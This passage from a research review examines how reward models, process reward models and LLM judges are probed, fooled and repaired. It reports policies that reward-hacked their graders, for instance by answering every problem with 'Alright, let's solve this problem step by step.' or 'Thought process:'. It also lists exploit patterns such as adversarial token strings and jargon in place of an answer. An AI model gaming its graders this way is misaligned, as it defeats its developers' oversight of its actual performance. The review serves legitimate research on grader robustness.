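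To find out when the search overlooks a bias, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three features that a program can detect reliably: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used one reward model in both roles, adding a bonus b to its score when it acted as the reward model and subtracting b when it acted as the judge:

reward model's score = r(x, y) + b + noise, if y has the feature

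judge's score = r(x, y) − b + noise, if y has the feature

The random noise represented the effects of everything else in an answer. They then checked whether the language model that proposes features in the first step named the planted feature.

For affirmative openings, the step often succeeded even when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. This suggests that the language model does not rely strictly on the scores. It may propose "starts with Sure" because that is an obvious thing to notice about a chatbot's answer. Guessing obvious features would not help it find a bias that nobody would think of.

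How often the feature appeared mattered more. The step succeeded most often when both answers with the feature and answers without it were common. If a feature appears in one answer in a hundred and the language model reads eight answers at a time, only about 8% of these groups contain it, so the model usually has no difference to notice. Each rate in the experiment comes from just ten trials, so the exact relationship between frequency and success is uncertain.

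Mutation can make up for some of this. Eight of the 17 final candidates appeared in 2% or fewer of the sampled answers, so the first step alone would probably have missed several. Wang and colleagues also compared three versions of the search, each limited to 320 descriptions. The five-round search did best, a three-round search with more variations per round came second, and a single round with many proposals came last. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because they ran each version once and only six topics produced anything to compare.

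Even with mutation, the search has to start from something in the sampled answers. It would have trouble finding the missing punctuation that Adv-RM found in a Nemotron model, unless a sampled answer contained a similar fault. A researcher could address this by giving the proposing model the answers from an adversarial search. That would combine Adv-RM's wider search with a description that a developer can use.

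The results also cover only one family of reward models, because calls to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, were expensive. The prompts were synthetic, and what counted as worse depended on the judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a more recent method, uses human votes. It proposes explanations for a reward model's choices in 50 preference pairs, and keeps an explanation only if the model's choice differed from the human preference and a counterfactual test in both directions supports the explanation. This avoids relying on an LLM judge to determine which answer is better, but 50 pairs contain few disagreements. If a reward model's choices differed from human preferences on a quarter of them, only about 12 pairs would be usable.

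### Starting from a fixed list

Researchers can also list the attributes first instead of running an open search. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used 15 attributes in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. To make the list, they asked GPT-4o what might explain the preferences in sample comparisons, then merged its suggestions with attributes from earlier work.

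For each pair, GPT-4o edits one attribute, either making the answer that the reward model scores higher worse or making the other answer better. If the edit flips the reward model's preference, the edited answer is a counterfactual; otherwise, it is a semifactual. For example, if two answers score 5 and 3, lowering the first score to 2 flips the preference, but lowering it to 4 does not. The preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which editing an attribute flips the preference. It doesn't measure the size of the change, so an attribute whose edit changes a score by 1 point in every pair can have a flip rate of zero if the original scores are far apart.

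Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare two small reward models that differed only in their training data. Both preferred an answer that withheld information about the owner of a phone number. Making that answer less polite or less assertive flipped the first model's preference but not the second's. The second model's preference flipped when the edit revealed sensitive information or made the answer less informative. The researchers concluded that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice. Ranking accuracy alone could not have revealed this difference, but the example is a single pair that the researchers selected as representative.

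Their most specific finding, which was not on the list, concerned the phrase "the hell". GPT-4o often inserted it when making replies such as "What do you mean?" less appropriate. The researchers noticed that some reward models scored the rude version higher, so they tested it on 110 pairs. Three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of pairs, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 30% and 15%. "Appropriateness" covers politeness, style and sarcasm, so a developer who saw only its flip rate would not have known to look for this phrase.

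A fixed list of known biases gives every reward model the same test, so developers can compare two models attribute by attribute, and a negative result is evidence that a model lacks the bias. If an open search doesn't report a preference for length, the reward model may have no such preference, or the search may never have tested for it. It seems best to run the fixed list on every new reward model and use an open search to extend it.

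### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to look for features in numerical representations of the text first, and describe them in words afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a long list of numbers from a few active features. Because only a few are active at a time, each feature often corresponds to something a person can name.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to preference data. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences. About four features were active in each pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. To test each description, the researchers had a second language model use it to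 label 300 other pairs, and they kept the feature only if the labels correlated with the feature's actual values.

Finally, they estimated how each feature z affected the raters' choices while holding length constant:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote. On votes from Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowered it by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points.

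In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the raters probably objected because the subject was irrelevant to the questions, not because they disliked sustainability itself. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to penalise the subject when a user asks about it. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested may have learned to favour jargon in a similar way, from a pattern that made sense in the training data but didn't apply elsewhere.

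Naming a feature also lets developers find the pairs responsible for it. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of the refusals that lost were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and performance on the other parts hardly changed.

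But this method describes the data, and a reward model may not learn every pattern in its data, or may acquire preferences from elsewhere. The preference for triple spaces, for example, probably doesn't come from raters. The estimates are also correlations, so a feature may predict votes only because it accompanies something else. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method is therefore better suited to finding preferences for style and subject matter than to finding confidently wrong answers.

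Features from inside a language model might help with those. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on such features and lists the ten most important ones for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Four relate to whether a statement is correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". The labels come from a public catalogue and need checking, because a feature with that name might respond to text that calls something false rather than to text that is false.

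Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable features of this kind that raise a reward model's score. Their first experiments were less fruitful than the search with language models, but they still consider the approach viable. Any feature found this way would need to be tested with counterfactual pairs, like their other candidates.

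## Probing graders of reasoning steps and final answers

Most of the reward models described so far score a whole answer by how much people would like it. For mathematics and other subjects with definite answers, developers often use graders that assess something narrower. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and a verifier checks whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Policies have still gamed both kinds of grader, getting nearly full marks without solving the problems.

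### How step scores become one score

To train a policy or choose among solutions, a developer usually needs one number per solution. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of process reward model that call for different rules. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used the score of the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score:

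R = r_n (Skywork)

R = min(r_1, …, r_n) (Qwen)

Here r_i is the score of step i, and n is the number of steps. Some invented scores show how the two rules differ:

| Answer | Step scores | Last step | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The same solution with a polished closing sentence | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| The opening sentence alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

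Under the last-step rule, a policy can raise a wrong solution's score by adding text at the end. The minimum rule prevents this because later text does not change the scores of earlier steps. But each extra step can lower the minimum, so this rule favours answers that make few claims.

The two models should also score the opening sentence of a solution to a very hard problem differently. Skywork should give it a low score because most attempts at the problem will fail, while Qwen should give it a high score because the sentence contains no error.

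Tiwari and colleagues set four criteria for a robust process reward model:

- **Style invariance:** rewording a solution without changing the reasoning should hardly change its score.
- **Logic sensitivity:** putting an error into the reasoning should lower the score substantially.
- **Adversarial resistance:** adding a string of tokens to a wrong solution should not raise its score much.
- **Optimisation alignment:** training a policy on the scores should also make more of its answers correct.

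They tested the first two with fixed edits, the third with a gradient search and the fourth with reinforcement learning.

### Fixed edits to the question and the solution

For the fixed edits, Tiwari and colleagues extended ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the errors, with thousands of edited versions. GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked them, and the researchers read the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model from each family. The table gives the average change in score:

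| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replacing the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

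Both models met the first criterion, but the results on the second were uneven. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that process reward models mainly detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen, whose score fell sharply when the numbers no longer matched or the reasoning contained a false assumption. Some of the assumptions may also have been harmless. In their printed example, the edit adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a calculation, which doesn't necessarily make the result wrong.

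The paper is inconsistent about which model detects an unrelated question. In the text, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to detect it. Their summary table gives Qwen the larger average fall, 0.32 against 0.20. The two accounts of Skywork can't both be right, because with the table's standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 17% of the changes could be as far from −0.20 as −0.8 is. In a caption, they also describe Qwen as failing to detect false assumptions, for which the table shows an average fall of 0.78. Someone would have to rerun the test to find out which model has which weakness.

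Xu, Dong and colleagues had made some of the same edits a year earlier in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). They sampled 32 solutions per question and measured how much each edit moved the score, up or down. Removing the question generally moved the score less than removing half of the steps or changing the question's numbers. They concluded that reward models score solutions on coherence, and that whether a solution follows from the problem has little effect.

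They also had reward models choose the best of several solutions under each condition. The figures are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks. Both Llama graders chose among solutions from the same small policy model. One of these graders scores only the whole solution.

| Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
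| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama whole-solution model, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process reward model, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Skywork row is weaker support for Xu and colleagues than it looks, because selection added only 2.1 points there before any edit, which left little for an edit to remove. The gain from selection was larger for the Llama models. Removing the question cut that gain by about a quarter, and substituting the wrong question eliminated it, which would not have happened if the grader ignored the question.

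Solutions also tend to repeat the facts of the problem. For example, one that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" reveals most of the question. The results therefore support the narrower claim that these graders can often rank solutions without the question, but do check whether a solution fits the question when they are given it. That check is part of checking correctness, though a solution can fit its question and still contain a bad inference.

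### Searching for tokens that raise the score

For the second tier, Tiwari and colleagues searched for a single string of tokens that would raise the scores of many wrong solutions. They used gradients, as some of the searches against whole-answer reward models do. For each position in the string, they assigned a probability to every token in the vocabulary, then adjusted these probabilities to raise the average score. A growing penalty pushed each position towards a single token.

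They ran the search on eight wrong solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and tested the resulting string on eight solutions from AIME 2025. They placed the string after the solution for Skywork. For Qwen, they placed it between the question and the solution, because under the minimum rule text after the first error could not raise the score.

| Process reward model | Held-out score without the string | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens |
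|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The same 100 tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", tripled the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score for wrong solutions that were not used in the search. One token raised that average by only 0.03. Tiwari and colleagues raised it much more with a single freely chosen embedding vector, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, but such a vector corresponds to no real token, so a policy could never write it.

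With eight solutions per test, the small changes for the other two models could easily be chance. Tiwari and colleagues say Qwen resisted the attack entirely and suggest that the minimum rule protects it, because raising one step's score pushes others down. But the search also did poorly on the solutions it was optimising. Qwen's average score on those fell from 0.658 without any added tokens to 0.355 with one and 0.437 with 100. The search was meant to raise these scores, so it probably failed. The minimum rule may be the reason, since only the lowest-scoring step guides the search at any moment.

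A failed gradient search therefore doesn't show that a reward model is robust. The third tier settled the matter for Qwen by another route.

### Training a policy on step scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

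With Skywork 1.5B as the grader, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Unlike the gradient search, which had to leave the wrong solution in place, the policy could stop writing solutions, and it learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score was nearly perfect.

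The high reward is better evidence that the graders failed than the low accuracy is. A policy this small rarely solves AIME problems, so the graders had few correct solutions to reward, and even a perfect grader might have taught it little. Training a second policy on known correct answers would have shown how much improvement was possible. But a grader that gives 0.8 or 1.0 to answers that are nearly all wrong has failed regardless of how much the policy could have improved.

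### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained on Skywork still wrote full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues asked what had earned the extra reward. They rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematics the same, and scored them again:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

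Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or about 43%, of the gain. The paper attributes that share to style and the remaining 57% to content.

This works only if rephrasing changes only the style and doesn't lower an ordinary solution's score. The fixed edits suggest it lowers the score slightly, but those results come from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and mostly easier problems. Tiwari and colleagues don't report scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing took 0.05 off the score of any solution to such a problem, the trained policy's style would account for (0.169 − 0.05) / 0.395, or 30% of the gain. GPT-4o may also have dropped a persuasive but empty remark or corrected a slip, which would have changed the score for reasons other than wording. Rewriting the untrained policy's solutions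 in the same way would remove much of this doubt, for the same reasons that Reber and colleagues rewrote every answer twice.

The other 57% of the gain can't be assumed to come from better reasoning either, because rephrasing keeps false claims, unnecessary derivations and the number of steps, all of which might raise the reward. Tiwari and colleagues themselves describe the trained solutions as elaborate but flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders, more cautiously reports that 43% of the gain vanishes when the responses are rephrased. This measurement sets no upper limit on how much of the gain came from gaming.

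### Verifiers that accept an empty answer

Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with a check on the final answer. Even just requiring an answer would have stopped the one-sentence policy. But if the check is an LLM judge, an opening sentence can fool it too.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found by accident that a judge can accept answers with no content. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and output YES or NO. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its answers as correct.

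They then built a probe from ten answers with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each answer to a range of judges on five sets of questions, which covered school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH and AIME) and open questions in many subjects. The false positive rate is the share of these answers that a judge accepted.

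| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K, and "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
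| General-Verifier (trained for this task) | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The general-purpose judges were instructed to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so the prompt did not encourage the error.

For training, the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average, because a policy needs only one opener that works. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" on 0.1% of AIME problems but "Thought process:" on 87%, and policies already use the latter phrase. The list of tested openers is also far from complete. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their openers and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the GSM8K questions.

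Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy and the one that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Qwen's step scores ended up producing nearly the same text, but for different reasons. The process reward model's score was defensible because an opening sentence contains no errors. The mistake was to treat the absence of errors as a measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and still marked an empty reply as a match. Requiring an answer fixes the first problem but not the second, because the judge was supposed to enforce that requirement.

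### Why judges accept empty answers, and a proposed fix

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the policy's answer. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions. Judges also often need to see an open question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree, so Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question only for mathematics.

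If judges accept empty answers because they solve the questions themselves, they should do so more often on easy questions. GPT-4o did, accepting 21.5% of empty answers on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME. But Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 had higher rates on AIME than on GSM8K, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

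Extra training data was the most effective fix. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it NO. A typical example is a statement that we need to find the mode, median and average, without finding them. They added these sentences to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers and trained two judges on the combined data. The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, although none of them had appeared in its training data. It still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

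Most of the difference from GPT-4o came from the original 160,000 examples. A judge built on the same language model and trained only on those examples already had an average rate of 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The extra data mainly improved the worst case. Zhao and colleagues targeted phrases that open a solution and left phrases that end one, such as a claim to have checked the result, to future work.

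A low false positive rate also isn't enough to recommend a verifier, so researchers have to report the false negative rate too. The smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers in its family, but its agreement with human verdicts was only 0.10. *Checking the Checkers* cites a less extreme case, in which a reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

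Even together, the two rates don't determine what a policy will learn. Suppose one verifier accepts "Solution" for every question, and another accepts a different wrong number for each. Both accept one wrong answer per question, but only the first rewards the same answer every time. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this factor by using 64 prompts, each with exactly one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and varying how many prompts share that answer. Sharing sometimes amplified reward hacking and sometimes suppressed it, so a wrong answer that works on every question is not always the bigger danger. The judge's prompt and the rule for extracting the answer can matter too. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) keeps both the same as in the later training run, so that the probe measures the reward the policy will receive.

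### Jargon in place of an answer

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested a grader with answers that look more substantial than an empty reply, which a person can easily spot. The grader checks answers to questions about images against a rubric. If a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. For other criteria, the language model awards no, half or full credit. To discourage shortcuts, the language model is not given the image, and it is not given the target when extracting a value.

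They wrote 250 answers of each of four kinds: answers with analysis but no conclusion, irrelevant answers, wrong but plausible answers, and adversarial answers. For the last kind, they first searched for patterns that earned undeserved credit and found three:

- **Authoritative circumlocution** replaces the answer with technical language. Asked to choose an option, the answer might refer to "the option matching the relevant diagnostic pattern" without naming it.
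- **A symbolic-equivalence bluff** presents sums, integrals or extra variables, and claims that they simplify to the desired result without giving it.
- **An incorrect final selection** follows mostly sound reasoning with the wrong choice, such as the root of an equation that should have been discarded.

The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit, first in its normal form and then with each safeguard removed:

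| Grader | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Sees the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Sees the target values | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four versions were about 95% accurate, so an ordinary test would not have shown any benefit from the safeguards. The improvements are modest, at 3 to 4 points on most of the harder cases. The normal grader still gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of the adversarial tests, and more often on the criteria checked by a program (21.4%) than on the others (13.7%). The program compares values exactly, but a language model can extract a value for it that the answer never stated. Yu and colleagues suspect that a grader that can see the image works out the answer itself and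 fills it in. Zhao and colleagues suspect something similar of their large judges.

These answers came from a deliberate search, but a policy can learn similar ones in ordinary training. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with an LLM judge as part of its reward learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs. The code overwhelmed the judge, which accepted the results. Adding a general check on style stopped this behavior.

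A verifier that uses a program instead of a language model can also be gamed if the program checks less than the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of trains heading east or west and asked for a logical rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models listed the direction of each train instead. The list classifies every example correctly, so it passes a verifier that checks only the classifications. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, but not in models without such training, such as GPT-4o. Testing each submitted rule on unseen trains would expose the shortcut, because the list gives no direction for new trains.

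## Retraining a reward model on its failures

Zhao and colleagues made their judge much harder to fool by adding 20,000 empty openings, labelled NO, to its training data. Researchers repair reward models similarly, by adding the bad answers they find as losers in new preference pairs. They can also change the training loss or correct the scores afterwards. Any of these repairs can lower accuracy on ordinary answers or create a new bias.

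### Turning a bad answer into a training pair

Bukharin and colleagues choose the winner in each new pair from ordinary answers that the reward model scores above the starting policy's average for that prompt, which makes a poor winner less likely. If the ordinary answer scores 1 and the adversarial one scores 4, the loss on the pair is 3.05, compared with 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with a 2-point gap.

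Pathmanathan and Huang also add good answers that score too low and label them as winners. They start from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggests these pairs influence the reward model most. They write a new version of each answer and keep it only if it reverses the original ranking.

One prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The new answer refuses, but is full of misspellings and random capitals. It scores −1.2, while an answer that gives instructions scores 2.1. Labelling the refusal as the better answer is correct on harm, but the reward model may also learn that garbled text is acceptable.

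Losing answers added to the training data can also teach the reward model unintended lessons. If every new losing answer lacks punctuation, the model can lower its loss by penalising missing punctuation. On a pair that is otherwise equal, a penalty of 5 points leaves a loss of 0.007, and a penalty of 10 points leaves 0.00005. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training always favours a slightly larger penalty. Eventually, the model might score a correct answer without punctuation below a false one with it. Developers can guard against this by adding pairs in which the correct answer lacks punctuation and still wins.

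Some labels will also be wrong, because nobody checks each pair. People confirmed between 79% and 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on three leading reward models. At 79%, about one in five added pairs would have a label that people might disagree with.

The new pairs also have to be mixed with the old ones. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned an existing reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, which is close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representation raised this only to 52.32%. Training a new model from scratch on the old and new pairs together gave 67.01%. Both groups therefore retrain from scratch, which takes more compute than fine-tuning.

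### What retraining on adversarial answers achieved

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model, and attacked that model to find more pairs. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. They used 8-billion-parameter reward models that they had trained themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining would fix the three leading models they had attacked.

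They then trained policies on the repaired model's scores. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation with a gold reward model, the policy's peak quality was only slightly higher, and the main benefit was that quality fell less later in training. A developer who stops training at the right moment would therefore gain little, but that moment is hard to identify without a gold reward model.

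Two rounds of Adv-RM take three times as much computation as an ordinary run, which uses 32 GPU hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, or 224 in total. Each round adds another attacking policy and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU hours.

Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse in the simulation. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial answers were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them. If so, adding new kinds of failure would help more than adding examples of the same kind.

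Retraining hardly affected ordinary accuracy, with the overall RewardBench score rising from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on ordinary chat and rose by 2.9 points on the Chat Hard part, where the differences between answers are subtler. These figures are not an independent check, because Bukharin and colleagues had also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep.

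Training a policy with the repaired reward model is a more useful retest than repeating the attack, because the policy was not trained to produce the kind of answer that the repair targeted. Bukharin and colleagues had two LLM judges and a separate reward model score the resulting policies. They also compared Adv-RM with RRM, a method that takes less compute and adds training pairs in which an answer to the prompt is compared with a random answer to another prompt. RRM did well, though policy training with it was less stable. Some of Adv-RM's benefit may therefore come from showing the reward model a wider range of bad answers, rather than from the adversarial search.

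### How Pathmanathan and Huang measured robustness

Pathmanathan and Huang tested their retrained models, which they call REFORM, with four edits that Llama 3 70B made to the test answers. The edits added unnecessary text, put harmful words in capitals, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. The measure was the percentage drop in win rate:

drop = 100 × (W − W′) / W

Here W is the ranking accuracy before the edit and W′ is the accuracy after editing the better answer. The printed formula divides pair by pair, which would divide by zero whenever the original ranking was wrong, so W and W′ are presumably meant to be averages. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 45% is 15 percentage points but counts as a 25% drop, so these figures can't be compared directly with the drops Wu and colleagues report in points.

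On average, REFORM had a smaller drop than ordinary training or RRM, but it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. The abstract of the published version by Pathmanathan and Huang gives an average improvement of 35% to 45%. If this is the share of the drop that retraining removed, a 25% drop would shrink to between 14% and 16%.

Accuracy on unedited pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine fewer correct pairs, which could easily be chance.

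Pathmanathan and Huang describe the added data as 5% of the training set, but their table lists 4,253 pairs added to 42,537, which is about 10%. That is two new pairs for every pair they selected, although their filter should have removed some of the new versions. The table may therefore show the maximum that the method could add.

The four edits are a partly independent retest. Pathmanathan and Huang chose them separately from the search, but the search also produced misspellings and odd capitals. Retraining did not protect the model against all the oddities included in the retraining data. Pathmanathan and Huang also used the repaired model in best-of-n and policy training, where a Gemini model rated the answers as slightly less harmful. They did not test it on fluent but false answers, which would be much less like the failures it was retrained on.

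### Training on paraphrases

A developer can also repair a reward model without knowing any of its failures. Wu and colleagues reasoned that two answers with the same meaning should get similar scores. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer in a dataset called HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of individual answers. They then trained the reward model with this loss:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

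Here s is the rating that the model should predict, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is the strength of the penalty, usually 10. Suppose the rating is 4, and the model scores the answer 4 and its paraphrase 3. The loss is 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. If both scores become 3.5, the loss is only 0.25. Scoring both 4 would be best, but the penalty means that the model can also reduce its loss by making its scores more consistent and slightly less accurate.

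Wu and colleagues compared the result with a reward model trained in the standard way, using both the original RewardBench pairs and the edited pairs of reWordBench:

| Part of RewardBench | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, with penalty | Edited pairs, standard | Edited pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
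| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the original pairs and raised it by 4.3 points on the edited ones. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from accidental cues rather than good judgement. A model that stops relying on such a cue, like the typeset box in the mathematics pairs, will do worse on a test where the cue always marks the right answer. Wu and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the edited pairs as the better measure of quality.

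That defence doesn't work for Safety, where accuracy fell on both kinds of pair. The drop between them still shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, which would look like an improvement to someone who checked only the drop. A model that ranked every pair at random would have almost no drop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Safety result occurred because HelpSteer2 lacks explicit safety examples.

This is the best retest of any repair described here, because many of the 28 edits were quite different from the paraphrases used in training. On Chat, the average drop from edits other than paraphrasing shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On Reasoning, it shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points even though the drop from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5, so the benefit did not depend on handling paraphrases better. The penalty may work by making the model less sensitive to surface wording in general.

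Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same ratings helped less, giving 80.8% accuracy on the edited Chat pairs. Wu and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per prompt and had each reward model choose one. An LLM judge preferred the choices of the model with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. The same LLM had written the paraphrases, so human votes would be more convincing.

### Removing a named preference

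If developers already know which attribute a reward model favours, they can try to remove only that preference. The simplest way is to delete every training pair that contains the attribute. Zhang and colleagues tried this with bold text and lists, which removed 57% of their data.

They obtained better results with a reward model that has two output layers, or heads. One head, r_A, is meant to represent quality, and the other, r_D, is meant to represent formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer won. A second loss separates their roles:

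correlation loss = |ρ(r_A, n)| − ρ(r_D, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The loss falls as r_A becomes less correlated with n and r_D becomes more correlated with it. After training, developers discard the formatting head, r_D, and use r_A. Zhang and colleagues write that they keep r_D, but this is probably a misprint, because their loss trains r_D to track formatting.

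Bold text is rare, so most batches contain little or none of it, which makes the correlation unstable. With a weak version of the correlation loss for bold text, accuracy on RewardBench's Chat part fell to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the formatted examples together and skipped the correlation loss for batches without any, and Chat accuracy recovered to 98.0%. The table gives the results for removing both preferences, after they took out RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had the formatting:

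| Training | Bold version preferred | List version preferred | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
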